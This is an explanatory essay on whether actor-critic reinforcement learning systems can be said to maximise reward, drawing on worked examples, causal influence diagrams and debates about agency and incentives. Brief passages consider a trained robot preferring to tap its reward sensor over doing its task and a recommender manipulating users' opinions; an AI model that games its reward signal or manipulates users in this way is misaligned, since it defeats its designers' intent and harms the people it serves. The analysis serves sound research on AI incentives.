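# Can an actor-critic system be described as maximising reward?

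## What the actor and the critic each do

Actor-critic methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a numerical score, the reward. They train two components side by side. The critic learns to predict how much reward will follow from a situation or a choice, and the actor learns to make the choices for which the critic predicts more reward. Engineers have used these methods since the 1980s, at first for small control problems and more recently for training large language models. People usually say that such a system maximises reward, but it is less clear that either component does so alone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses actor-critic systems as a simple example of the wider question of when a group of agents counts as one agent with a goal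 of its own.

### Reward, value and policy

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each time step the robot is in some *state*, here a high or low battery. It then takes an *action*, which can be searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, or (on a low battery) going back to recharge. After each action it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. The reward is 1 for each can, −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may be random. For example, on a low battery the robot might search with probability 0.7 and recharge with probability 0.3.

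Total reward over time is what matters, but most methods discount later rewards. The next reward counts in full, and each later one is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every additional step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the total. The discounted sum of all future rewards is the *return*.

A *value function* gives the return to expect from each state if the policy stays the same. A *Q-function* does the same for each action in each state. Value can differ greatly from reward. Recharging earns the robot no reward, but it leads to a full battery and so to more cans, and it may well have the highest Q-value of the three actions. The environment provides the rewards, but the critic has to estimate values from experience and keep updating them as the policy changes.

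### One update, with numbers

For example, an episode might consist of one state, a choice between two actions, A and B, and one reward. The actor stores a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If both scores are 0, each action has a probability of 0.5. The critic stores one number, its prediction of the reward, which is currently 0.5.

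Suppose the actor picks A and the reward is 1. The reward exceeds the prediction by 0.5. The actor's scores then change by a rule that Sutton and Barto derive from the slope of expected reward:

- chosen action: add (step size) × (reward − prediction) × (1 − its probability)
- other action: subtract (step size) × (reward − prediction) × (its probability)

With a step size of 0.4, A's score rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 and B's falls by 0.1. Softmax turns scores of 0.1 and −0.1 into a probability of about 0.55 for A. The critic moves its prediction part of the way towards the actual reward. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction becomes 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

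The difference between reward and prediction drives both changes, and the critic's change then shrinks the next difference. If the actor picks A again and earns 1 again, the difference is only 0.4, and A's score goes up by about 0.07 instead of 0.1. If the first reward had been 0, A's score would have fallen by 0.1 and the prediction would have dropped to 0.4. If the reward exactly equals the prediction, neither component changes, however large the reward is.

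Barto, Sutton and Anderson published an early, simpler actor-critic algorithm in 1983, in the form of a small artificial neural network. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000) proved that algorithms of this kind converge under stated conditions.

### Two ways for the actor to use the critic

In the example the critic's number serves as a *baseline*: the algorithm subtracts it from the reward, and the actor learns from the difference. As long as the baseline does not depend on which action the actor took, its value does not change the average update. Sutton and Barto remark that one could set it to 1000. We can check this by working out what happens to A's score when A always gives a reward of 1, B always gives 0, both probabilities stay at 0.5 and the step size is 0.4.

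| Baseline | Change in A's score if the actor picks A | Change if it picks B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 1000 | −199.8 | +200 | +0.1 |

A bad baseline makes learning very erratic, which can ruin it in practice. But it does not, on average, push the actor towards the wrong action, because the information about which action is better comes from the rewards received. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) both use this baseline design. PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy.

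In the other design, the critic is a Q-function, and the actor shifts probability towards whichever action has the higher Q-value, without using the reward. Suppose the critic wrongly assigns 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B, while the actual rewards are still 1 for A and 0 for B. The actor picks A and receives a reward of 1. A simple version of the update, which Sutton and Barto call an all-actions method, changes A's score by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.06. The probability of A falls from 0.5 to about 0.47, even though A has just been rewarded. With a baseline of 0.5, the same event raised it to 0.55.

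The reward of 1 updates the critic, raising its entry for A from 0.2 to 0.36. If the actor chose only A, it would take seven such rewards in total to raise that entry above B's 0.8. It would take fewer if the actor also tried B, because B's entry would then fall. Until A's entry exceeds B's, every update pushes the actor towards B, the worse action.

Several well-known methods for choosing continuous actions, such as how much torque to apply to a robot's joint, work this way. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's Q-value. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics to reduce overestimates, and soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. In all three, the received reward affects the actor only through the critic.

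The designs are harder to tell apart when a task has more than one step. A2C and PPO usually do not wait for the full return. In the simplest case, they take the reward just received, add the critic's discounted prediction for the next state, and subtract its prediction for the current one. Using one prediction to correct another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. Sutton and Barto call a predictor a "critic" only if it is used for bootstrapping, and a "baseline" if it is only subtracted. Researchers working on language models tend to call both critics.

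PPO has the form of the baseline design, but a single parameter sets how much it bootstraps and therefore how much it depends on the critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) calculates how much weight the received return carries at the first step of a long episode. At the paper's three settings, the weight is roughly 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51. The only reward in these tasks comes at the end, so the remaining weight falls on differences between the critic's predictions. At the lowest setting, PPO learns almost entirely from the critic at early steps, and the protection that the table illustrates is mostly gone.

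Some evidence suggests that a critic also affects what the actor learns, even when its official role is to be a baseline. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO and related methods on video games and other benchmarks, with the actor and critic either sharing a neural network or using separate ones. Separate networks specialised: in one set of games, the actor's network carried 23% more information about which action the program had just taken, and the critic's carried 48% less. They also found that a separate critic tended to bias the actor's updates in ways that made the critic's prediction task easier, and so influenced which experience the system gathered. This does not contradict the arithmetic in the table, which concerns the average of a single plain update, whereas PPO bootstraps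 and reuses each batch for several updates.

### Which language models still train with a critic

The first systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned raw language models into usable assistants, mostly relied on PPO with a learned critic. This method needs a lot of memory. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) lists four models that training typically holds in memory: the actor, the critic, a frozen copy of the original model that keeps the actor from drifting too far, and a reward model. The reward model scores a finished answer, and that score is the reward. The critic predicts the score while the answer is still incomplete. The critic also takes a lot of compute to train, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) counts among PPO's main drawbacks.

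Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO uses their average reward as the baseline. If one answer out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the good answer gets a credit of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The original version then divides these credits by the spread of the group's rewards. Every token, or word fragment, in an answer receives the same credit. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Some other methods also have no critic, including variants of REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each update by the actual return.

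According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from March 2026, likewise says that PPO with a critic used to dominate and that recent work favours critic-free methods. But critics have been coming back. Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), VAPO (2025) and SAO (2026) all train one and report strong results against GRPO.

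Wei and colleagues studied when a critic is worth having, using more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. PPO, which has a critic, generally did better than GRPO, which doesn't, when each update drew on few samples, but GRPO caught up as the batches grew. For agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the GPU time (an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342). With 2,048 attempts, the methods performed equally well and GRPO used 18 to 29% less compute. The terminal experiments used a single training run per setting, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the general pattern also appeared in mathematics problems and simulated control tasks. The critic was more useful on longer tasks, which suggests that critics will matter more if training moves towards long tasks where each attempt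 takes a lot of compute.

These are published methods, and the largest companies may use different ones internally. Still, reinforcement learning on a language model no longer implies a critic. GRPO trains the actor without a learned predictor of reward, so the question of how an actor and a critic combine does not arise in that form.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* helps to state the difference between the designs exactly. It shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from one variable to another when the second depends directly on the first. Each variable also has a rule that sets its value from the variables that point to it, plus some chance. In the baseline design, one arrow runs directly from the reward to the change in the actor's scores, and another runs there from the critic's prediction. In the critic-climbing design, the reward has no direct arrow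 to that change and affects the actor only through the critic's table. Jørgensen and colleagues add a convention in which squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for utilities, the quantities that the decisions are supposed to maximise.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, overriding that variable's own rule and leaving every other rule in place. If A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, someone who observes a reward of 1 can infer that the actor picked A, but someone who sets the reward to 1 learns nothing about the action, which is still equally likely to be A or B. An intervention on the critic could fix its table permanently at 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A critic-climbing actor would then drift towards B for as long as training lasts, whatever reward A gives. In the baseline design, the actor still learns to pick A when the prediction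 is permanently fixed at 0.5.

### The puzzle

The critic is trained only to predict reward accurately. Correctly predicting a reward of 0 counts as much as correctly predicting a reward of 1, so this training doesn't favour high rewards. In the critic-climbing design, the actor is trained to move towards whatever actions the critic rates highly, even if they are worthless. So in the one-step game that Jørgensen and colleagues borrow from earlier work, neither the actor nor the critic has the reward itself as its utility. Together, they still usually collect a lot of reward.

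The puzzle is weaker in the baseline design, where the reward enters the actor's update directly, so one could say that training pushes the actor towards reward. The puzzle returns as PPO relies more on bootstrapping.

Sutton and Barto write that an agent's only objective is to maximise its total reward. They mean the whole agent, but they allow that one may draw the line between agent and environment in different places for different purposes. If the agent is the actor alone, the signal it receives from outside is the critic's output, whereas if the agent includes both components, that signal is the reward. Nobody gave either component the goal of collecting reward, but once the critic has become accurate, the easiest way to predict what the pair will do is to work out which action yields the most reward.

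## Different meanings of maximising reward

The claim that a reinforcement learning system maximises reward may refer to its purpose, its training, its results or its preferences, and a single text can shift between these meanings. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a thesis, gives every agent the simple objective of maximising future rewards. It then says that a hiker's behaviour will depend on what produces the rewards, and that the most effective agents are those that reach a stream unharmed. The first statement defines the problem, while the other two describe how behaviour responds to rewards and how well it turns out. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks the problem is not only loose wording. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he writes that he did a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning and still held a mistaken belief about what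 trained agents pursue.

The phrase can make at least five claims:

1. *Design*: the designers built the algorithm to raise expected reward.
2. *Update*: each update moves in the direction that raises expected reward.
3. *Outcome*: the behaviour finally reached earns the most reward available.
4. *Adaptation*: the behaviour would change suitably if actions led to reward in a different way.
5. *Preference*: the trained agent would choose reward over the task if the two came apart.

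### Design and updates

The design claim is the easiest to establish because it concerns what people intended. A paper that derives the algorithm from the gradient of expected reward is good evidence, as are the engineers' notes, and nobody has to run the program. The claim can be true even if the program has a serious bug. If a programmer types a minus sign instead of a plus in the update rule, the designers still built the algorithm to raise reward, but every update now tends to lower it.

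Checking the update claim requires a calculation or a measurement. A small update changes the expected reward J by approximately the sum, over all the actor's parameters, of the slope of J with respect to each parameter times the change in that parameter. The claim holds if this sum is positive on average. It need not be positive every time, because a single update depends on chance and, with a bad baseline, can lower the score of the better action.

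In the earlier game with actions A and B, only A earns a reward, so J is the probability of A. When both probabilities are 0.5, the slope of J is 0.25 for A's score and −0.25 for B's. The average update in the baseline design changes the scores by +0.1 and −0.1, which raises J by about 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05. The critic-climbing actor, whose critic wrongly rates B above A, changes the scores by −0.06 and +0.06, which lowers J by about 0.03. Its designers also wanted more reward, but the claim that its updates raise J is false as long as the critic ranks the actions wrongly.

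Updates that each raise the reward may not lead to the highest possible reward. For example, an actor might set a dial between 0 and 10, where reward peaks at 1 for a setting of 2 and at 5 for a setting of 8, and falls to 0 between them. If the actor starts at 3 and only tries small adjustments, every update moves the setting closer to 2. The actor then stays at 2 and earns a fifth of the maximum reward.

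### A rock, a firm and a thermostat

To test the outcome claim, we need to know both how much reward a system gets and the most it could get. We can calculate that maximum for a small game, but usually nobody knows it for a large task. The evidence then shows at most that one system gets more reward than the others people have tried.

The claim also doesn't depend on how the behaviour came about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If we define reward as the reduction in the flow of water, nothing could get more reward than this rock. But nobody designed the rock and it does not learn, so the design and update claims are both false of it. The adaptation claim is false too, because in a wider pipe the rock would stay the same size and water would run past it.

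Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues (2018), under which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by assuming it has a goal. That definition depends only on the system's actual behaviour, so the rock may meet it by accident. Kenton and colleagues instead propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

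The contrasting case is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. Suppose production costs nothing and the firm sells 100 − 10p units at a price of p. Its profit is p × (100 − 10p), which is highest at a price of 5, where it equals 250. Customers then become more sensitive to price, and sales fall to 100 − 20p. The firm would now sell nothing at the old price. The best price is now 2.5, for a profit of 125, and a firm that learns of the change and lowers its price to 2.5 satisfies the adaptation claim. A vending machine with a fixed price of 5 would have earned the same 250 in the original market. Sales data from that market could not distinguish the firm from the machine, because they behave differently only when demand changes.

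Evidence for adaptation therefore has to come from an experiment, or at least from reliable knowledge of how the system works. In such an experiment, someone changes how actions lead to reward, gives the system a chance to find out, and looks at what it does next. Without that chance, a failure to adapt is not evidence against the claim. For example, the firm might keep charging 5 because nobody has told it about its customers. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test on causal graphs.

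A firm can also adapt to a change without achieving the best outcome. If it always charges a fifth more than the best price, it will charge 6 in the first market and 3 in the second. It responds sensibly to the change, but its profits of 240 and 120 are both slightly below the maximum.

The thermostat is harder to classify. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will not adapt and will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making it colder. But if the designers had known about the alteration, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not a frozen policy, because it would change only if someone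 retrained it.

They regard this as an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But including that process makes the test easy to pass. A doorstop together with its manufacturer would also adapt to a change in doors, and few people would say that we learn much about the doorstop from this. Including the creation process is easier to justify for an actor-critic system that is still learning, because the process that changes its behaviour is part of the program. Anyone who makes the adaptation claim about such a system still has to specify which components it covers and whether they are still learning.

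### Reward without the pizza

Turner illustrates the preference claim with a slice of pizza. You take a bite, and the taste releases reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led you to eat it. Normally the pizza and the reward arrive together. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably makes choices like taking the reward without the pizza rather than the pizza without the reward. Such an agent does not need to represent reward explicitly or search for ways to obtain it.

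Ordinary training results can't establish the preference claim if the task and the reward always went together in training. We would need to separate them and observe the choice several times. Suppose the can-collecting robot gets its reward from a counter with a sensor. A tester could let it choose between tapping the sensor, which earns the reward without a can, and picking up a can while the counter is off. If the robot picks up the can, the preference claim is false of it, even if it earned the highest possible reward throughout training. If it reliably chooses the sensor but clumsily misses some of the available reward, the preference claim is true of it but the outcome claim is false.

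Adaptation can also occur without preference. If the engineers reprogram the counter to reward bottles and continue the training, the robot will probably learn to collect bottles. This supports the adaptation claim for the robot and its training process together, but the trained robot might still ignore the sensor. Turner argues that trained policies will not, in general, be reward optimisers, but the definition does not depend on this further claim about what training produces.

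The pizza example is less useful as a test of people. Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He also doubts that pleasure is the same as the signal the brain learns from, so even this choice would not show that people are reward optimisers. The test does not apply to the one-step game with actions A and B, because that game has no separate task to choose over the reward.

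### Does a goal have to be inside the system?

If a system passes the adaptation test, whether reward is its goal depends on what it takes to have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers this in terms of prediction in *True Believers* (1981). We can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts or, more easily, from its design, by assuming it will ring at the set time. For more complicated things, we often adopt what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, a chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program can predict that the computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

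On Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires. Dennett answers the objection that the method works on everything with the example of a lectern. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

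Another objection is that goals would then depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians with unlimited knowledge of physics could predict a stockbroker's every movement without mentioning what the stockbroker wants. Dennett answers that they would still miss something real. The broker could have ordered the same 500 shares with countless other movements of fingers and vocal cords, and the market would have reacted in almost the same way. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but the success of its predictions is an objective fact.

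Dennett counts a thermostat as a minimal case of a system with beliefs and desires, while Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent unless they include its designers. The two views are closer than this difference suggests, since Kenton and colleagues say that readers may take their definition either as an alternative to the intentional stance or as an elaboration of it. As an elaboration, it requires the ascribed goal to keep predicting behaviour after the consequences of actions have changed. The goal of a warm room does not meet this requirement, because it predicts the thermostat's behaviour while the heater works normally but not once the heater cools the room.

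Other views require something inside the system that represents the goal. The strongest version that Dennett discusses is the language of thought hypothesis, which says that each belief corresponds to a physical state in the brain, with parts that match the parts of the sentence expressing the belief. Dennett expects some weakened version to prove correct for humans, mainly because nobody has thought of another way for a finite brain to handle so many possible situations. But he treats this as a separate empirical question, so someone can doubt that the brain contains such states and still accept that beliefs and desires predict what people do. For groups, Jørgensen and colleagues cite List and Pettit (2011), who say that a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both.

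It is hard to say whether an actor-critic system has reward as its goal. The critic's table represents reward, but predicting reward is not the same as having it as a goal. The actor acts on the critic's ratings but may contain nothing that represents reward. If having a goal requires both representing it and tending to act on that representation, the whole system is a better candidate than either component.

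Jørgensen and colleagues judge agency by behaviour. They ascribe it to a group when treating the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does, though they don't claim that this captures the whole philosophical concept of agency. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a commentary on Dennett for people who work on AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, instead of whether it is one. This approach suits the outcome and adaptation claims, which concern behaviour that we can predict and check. It does not settle the preference claim without evidence from cases where pursuing reward and pursuing the task would lead to different behaviour.

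The answers in the table are first impressions, and they apply to the critic-climbing design while both components are still learning. In the plain baseline design, the actor's entry for the update claim would be "yes, on average".

| Claim | Actor | Critic | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Indirectly: its designers built it to follow the critic | No: its designers built it to predict reward | Yes |
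| Update | Only if the critic ranks the actions correctly | No: its updates reduce prediction error | Often, but not while the critic is misleading |
| Outcome | Plausible if the critic is accurate | Does not apply: it chooses no actions in the environment | Plausible in simple tasks if the critic is accurate |
| Adaptation | Not by itself: with a fixed critic, it keeps following the old ratings | Its predictions change, but towards accuracy and not towards more reward | Plausible |
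| Preference | Unknown without a test | Unlikely: its training does not favour high reward | Unknown without a test |

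## A one-step model in which neither part pursues reward

Several of the table's entries for the whole system are only "plausible". A model small enough to work out by hand makes the question more precise. Kenton and colleagues describe such a model of the critic-climbing design, with two decisions and a single reward. It is a *game*, a causal graph in which each decision belongs to an agent with its own utility.

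### The game

The actor chooses an action, A. The action influences a state, S, which determines how likely the reward, R, is. The critic chooses Q, a table with a predicted reward for each action. The prediction for the actor's chosen action is Y = Q(A). Kenton and colleagues make Y the actor's utility. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², the negative of the squared prediction error, so its highest possible value is 0.

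Jørgensen and colleagues give general formulas for a version with two actions, two states and a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the probability of a reward is 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.1, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.8. The probability of a reward is then:

- action 0: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27
- action 1: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

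An exact critic has these two numbers in its table. The actor can therefore get a utility of 0.27 or 0.76, and it takes action 1, which is also the action more likely to earn a reward.

The critic gains nothing by overestimating reward. The reward is always 0 or 1, so a prediction of 0.76 for action 1 is never exactly right, but it has the smallest average squared error, 0.1824. A prediction of 1 would raise the error to 0.24. The actor never takes action 0 here, so the critic's utility would be the same with any entry for action 0 that left the actor's choice unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues' formulas set both entries to the exact expected rewards.

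Neither utility is the reward, and each can rise when the reward falls. If someone replaced the critic's table with fixed entries of 0.95 for action 0 and 0.5 for action 1, the actor would switch to action 0. Its utility would rise from 0.76 to 0.95, while the probability of a reward would fall from 0.76 to 0.27. If someone removed the reward from both states, the critic could predict 0 for everything and never be wrong. Its average utility would rise from −0.1824 to its maximum of 0, even though the pair would earn no reward.

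### Which variables an agent has a reason to influence

An agent can have a reason to influence something it does not value for its own sake. For example, a driver who only wants to arrive has a reason to keep fuel in the tank. So even though neither component has reward as its utility, one of them might still need the reward, or the state that produces it, as a means to something else.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a test for this in *Agent Incentives*, using *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs that mark an agent's decision and its utility. Suppose the agent could choose how its decision affects some variable X, separately from everything else the decision affects. If that choice would matter to its expected utility, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X, or a control incentive for short.

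One example is a program that recommends posts to a user and gets its utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. To test for a control incentive on opinions, we keep the posts the same but imagine that the user has the opinions that other posts would have produced. Under the formal definition, the program has this incentive if the expected number of clicks changes under every optimal policy.

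We can run the same test on the numbers above. An ordinary agent that chooses A and has R as its utility takes action 1, and its expected utility is 0.76. If we keep the action at 1 but give S the value it would have had under action 0, the expected utility falls to 0.27, so this agent has a control incentive on S. The actor in the game has Q(A) as its utility instead. The same change to S leaves its utility at 0.76, because the table entry has not changed. The actor's choice does raise the probability of state 1 from 0.1 to 0.8, but for the actor this is a side effect. Everitt and colleagues' definition excludes side effects, even those that every optimal policy would have.

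They also prove that one can often rule out a control incentive without any numbers. A diagram allows for a control incentive on X exactly when it has a *directed path*, a route that follows the arrows forwards, from the decision through X to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, a different decision cannot change X, and if no path leads from X to the utility, a change in X cannot change the utility, so in either case there is no incentive whatever the numbers are. When there is a path from the decision through X to the utility, some choice of numbers creates the incentive, but others may not.

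The game's arrows are A → S → R, A → Y, Q → Y, Y → W and R → W. The criterion applies to diagrams with one decision, so we have to check each agent separately and treat the other's policy as fixed.

| Agent and variable | Can the agent's decision affect the variable? | Can the variable affect the agent's utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, state S | Yes | No |
| Actor, reward R | Yes | No |
| Critic, state S | No | Yes |
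| Critic, reward R | No | Yes |

The actor can affect the reward but gets no utility from it. The critic's utility depends on the reward, but its decision cannot affect the reward because there is no arrow from Q to A. Although the actor follows the critic's table, in Jørgensen and colleagues' formulas it responds to the critic's policy rather than to a table it reads during the round. The actor has already settled on an action when the round begins, so a change to Q comes too late to alter it.

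Other definitions of an incentive give similar results. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) defines an *intervention incentive*, which an agent has on X if it would gain from setting X directly, whether or not its decision can affect X. The critic has this incentive on the reward, because a constant reward would be easy to predict, but a reward fixed at 0 would serve it just as well as one fixed at 1. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intentions, which concern why an agent chose its policy, from control incentives, which concern whether the agent would gain or lose from control over a variable. The paper shows that the two share a graphical criterion, so the actor, considered alone, does not intentionally bring about state 1 either.

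### Christiano's objection

The results in the table are reasonable descriptions of two components, but they mislead when someone draws a diagram with only one component as an agent and takes the result to describe the whole system. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in a private communication in 2019. He questioned whether incentive analysis with causal influence diagrams was reliable, because an apparently sensible diagram of an actor-critic system gives the wrong answer.

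In that diagram, the critic is the only agent. A is an ordinary chance variable, and Y is only an intermediate step between Q and W. Drawing it this way is understandable because the actor only does what the table recommends, so the critic seems to make all the real decisions. The only path from Q to W goes through Y and does not pass through S or R, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on either. It seems to follow that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward.

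Christiano does not appear to have published the objection himself. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* thanks him among the people who discussed the work or read drafts, and he is not among the commenters on the Alignment Forum post where Kenton and colleagues answered the objection. They summarise it in only a few sentences, so it is hard to know how far he meant it to go.

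Kenton and colleagues reply that the conclusion is wrong because the system is trying to influence both variables "in an intuitive and practical sense". To see what this means, suppose we swap the rewards of the two states, so that a reward has probability 0.9 in state 0 and 0.2 in state 1. Once the critic has adjusted, its table contains 0.83 for action 0 and 0.34 for action 1. The actor then takes action 0, which leads to state 0 with probability 0.9. Before the swap, the system ended up in state 1 four times out of five. In both cases it usually brings about the state where a reward is more likely, which would be a strange coincidence if its effect on the state were merely a side effect.

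They argue that the diagram is faulty because it leaves out the actor's decision and utility. The critic has no control incentive on the reward, but it is a mistake to apply this to the whole system. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent criterion does not apply to it. They say that someone would need to develop a multi-agent concept of incentives to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic.

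This explains where the wrong answer came from but doesn't provide the right one. If we add the actor as a second agent and check each agent separately, as in the table, we still find no incentive to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues also offer a simpler diagram, A → S → R, with one agent whose utility is R. Its path allows a control incentive on both S and R, but as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, the diagram needs a justification that Kenton and colleagues did not give.

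Adding the missing arrow from Q to A would not make the critic pursue reward. Suppose the critic is still the only agent, but the actor reads the table in each round. There is then a path Q → A → S → R → W, and the criterion allows for a control incentive on S and R, but this would be an incentive to make the reward predictable. If action 0 never produced a reward and action 1 still produced one with probability 0.76, such a critic could enter 0.01 for action 0 and 0 for action 1. The actor would take action 0, the squared error would be only 0.0001, and the pair would receive no reward. An ordinary critic's update takes the action as given and only corrects the prediction, so it does not optimise for this outcome. However, Garcin and colleagues found that separate critics tended to bias the actor towards easier predictions, which suggests that a milder version can still occur.

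The same difficulty affects a proposal for making recommendation systems safer. Everitt and colleagues suggested that designers could stop a recommender from manipulating its users by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender is then in the same position as the actor in the game, and under the criterion it has no control incentive on the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that such a model usually learns from past clicks. If posts began to change people's opinions in a different way, the click data would change, then the model's predictions, and then the recommender's choice of posts, so the recommender would still be adapting to how it influences people.

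Everitt and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They specified that the model must predict what the original user would click on, for example by learning from posts that users saw one at a time. No such precaution is possible for an actor-critic system, since the critic has to learn how actions lead to reward, including through the state. The actor's lack of a control incentive is therefore little reassurance about what the system will do. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the graphical analysis only if the rules behind the non-decision variables do not depend on other rules. The critic-only diagram breaks this condition because it treats A as a chance variable, although the rule that produces A changes whenever the critic's policy changes.

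### A sceptical argument

Someone could accept this diagnosis and still deny that the system as a whole seeks reward. The game suggests an argument for that position, in which "seeking" something means having it as one's utility:

1. The actor seeks a high prediction.
2. The critic seeks an accurate prediction.
3. So no part of the system seeks reward.
4. A whole has only the goals that its parts have.
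5. So the whole system does not seek reward.

The claim that the actor seeks a high prediction fits the critic-climbing design, where the actor is updated to raise the critic's prediction, but it is doubtful when the critic is only a baseline. In that case, a higher prediction reduces the credit an action gets for the same reward, and on average it does not change which action the updates favour. PPO falls between the two designs, and its position depends on how much it bootstraps.

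This may explain a disagreement in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' post. One commenter tried to draw the diagram for Sutton and Barto's one-step actor-critic algorithm and concluded that a single agent modelled it best, with the critic as part of the rule that produces the action. That algorithm uses the received reward directly in the actor's update, so it differs slightly from the system in the game, and a single agent describes it more naturally.

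The claim that the critic aims at accuracy is harder to deny, since its training measures accuracy. But we can doubt that accuracy is the goal of a separate agent. Someone who wants a good meal goes to the restaurant where they expect to eat best. We could say that this person seeks a high prediction and that their memory of past meals seeks accuracy, but we would not conclude that they don't care about the meal. Anyone choosing between actions has to rely on the reward they expect, because the actual reward has not arrived yet. If the critic's table plays the role of the system's beliefs about reward, choosing the action with the highest entry is what an agent that wanted reward would do.

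The sceptic can fairly reply that people who find their memory has misled them stop relying on it, whereas the actor in the game follows its table however inaccurate it is. If the entries were fixed at 0.95 and 0.5, the actor would take action 0 forever. The comparison with beliefs is therefore much better while the critic is still learning from rewards than after someone has frozen it.

The inference that no part seeks reward also depends on how we divide up the system. It is sound in the game, because the actor and the critic are the only agents and neither has R as its utility. A real program also contains the rules that update them, and in the baseline design one of those rules uses the reward. The modeller's choice of variables affects this division too. In the same online discussion, a co-author of the paper expected that merging variables would not usually change whether a system contains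 any agency, but allowed that it could change the number of agents, and gave the actor-critic game as an example. If we merge the critic into the rule behind A, the remaining part may seek reward.

The weakest premise is that a whole has only the goals that its parts have. An investment fund might give analysts a bonus for accurate forecasts and traders a bonus for buying whatever the analysts rate highest. Nobody's pay would depend on the fund's profit, but when the most profitable investment changed, the analysts' forecasts would change and the traders would move the money. A competitor trying to predict the fund's next purchase would do well to ask which investment would make the most profit.

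The sceptic could answer that the profit motive belongs to the owner who designed the bonuses, just as the aim of collecting reward belongs to the engineers who built the actor-critic system. The fund's goal probably did come from the owner, but the fund would keep behaving the same way if the owner lost interest. Some groups may also have no designer. Jørgensen and colleagues mention pollinating insects and flowering plants as a team whose members may not share an objective, though it is less obvious what the team's goal would be. They also cite List and Pettit's view that a group can be an agent even if its members have no beliefs or desires in common.

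It is much more plausible that the goals of a whole depend on both the goals of its parts and how the parts are connected. But the sceptical conclusion does not follow from this weaker premise, because the connection can determine whether the whole pursues reward. Suppose a programming error makes the actor read the table's two entries in the wrong order. The actor still picks the highest number it reads, and the critic still predicts the reward for each action correctly, so both have the same aims as before. But the actor now reads 0.76 for action 0 and takes it, so the pair reliably chooses the action that earns less.

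## Identifying agents by what they adapt to

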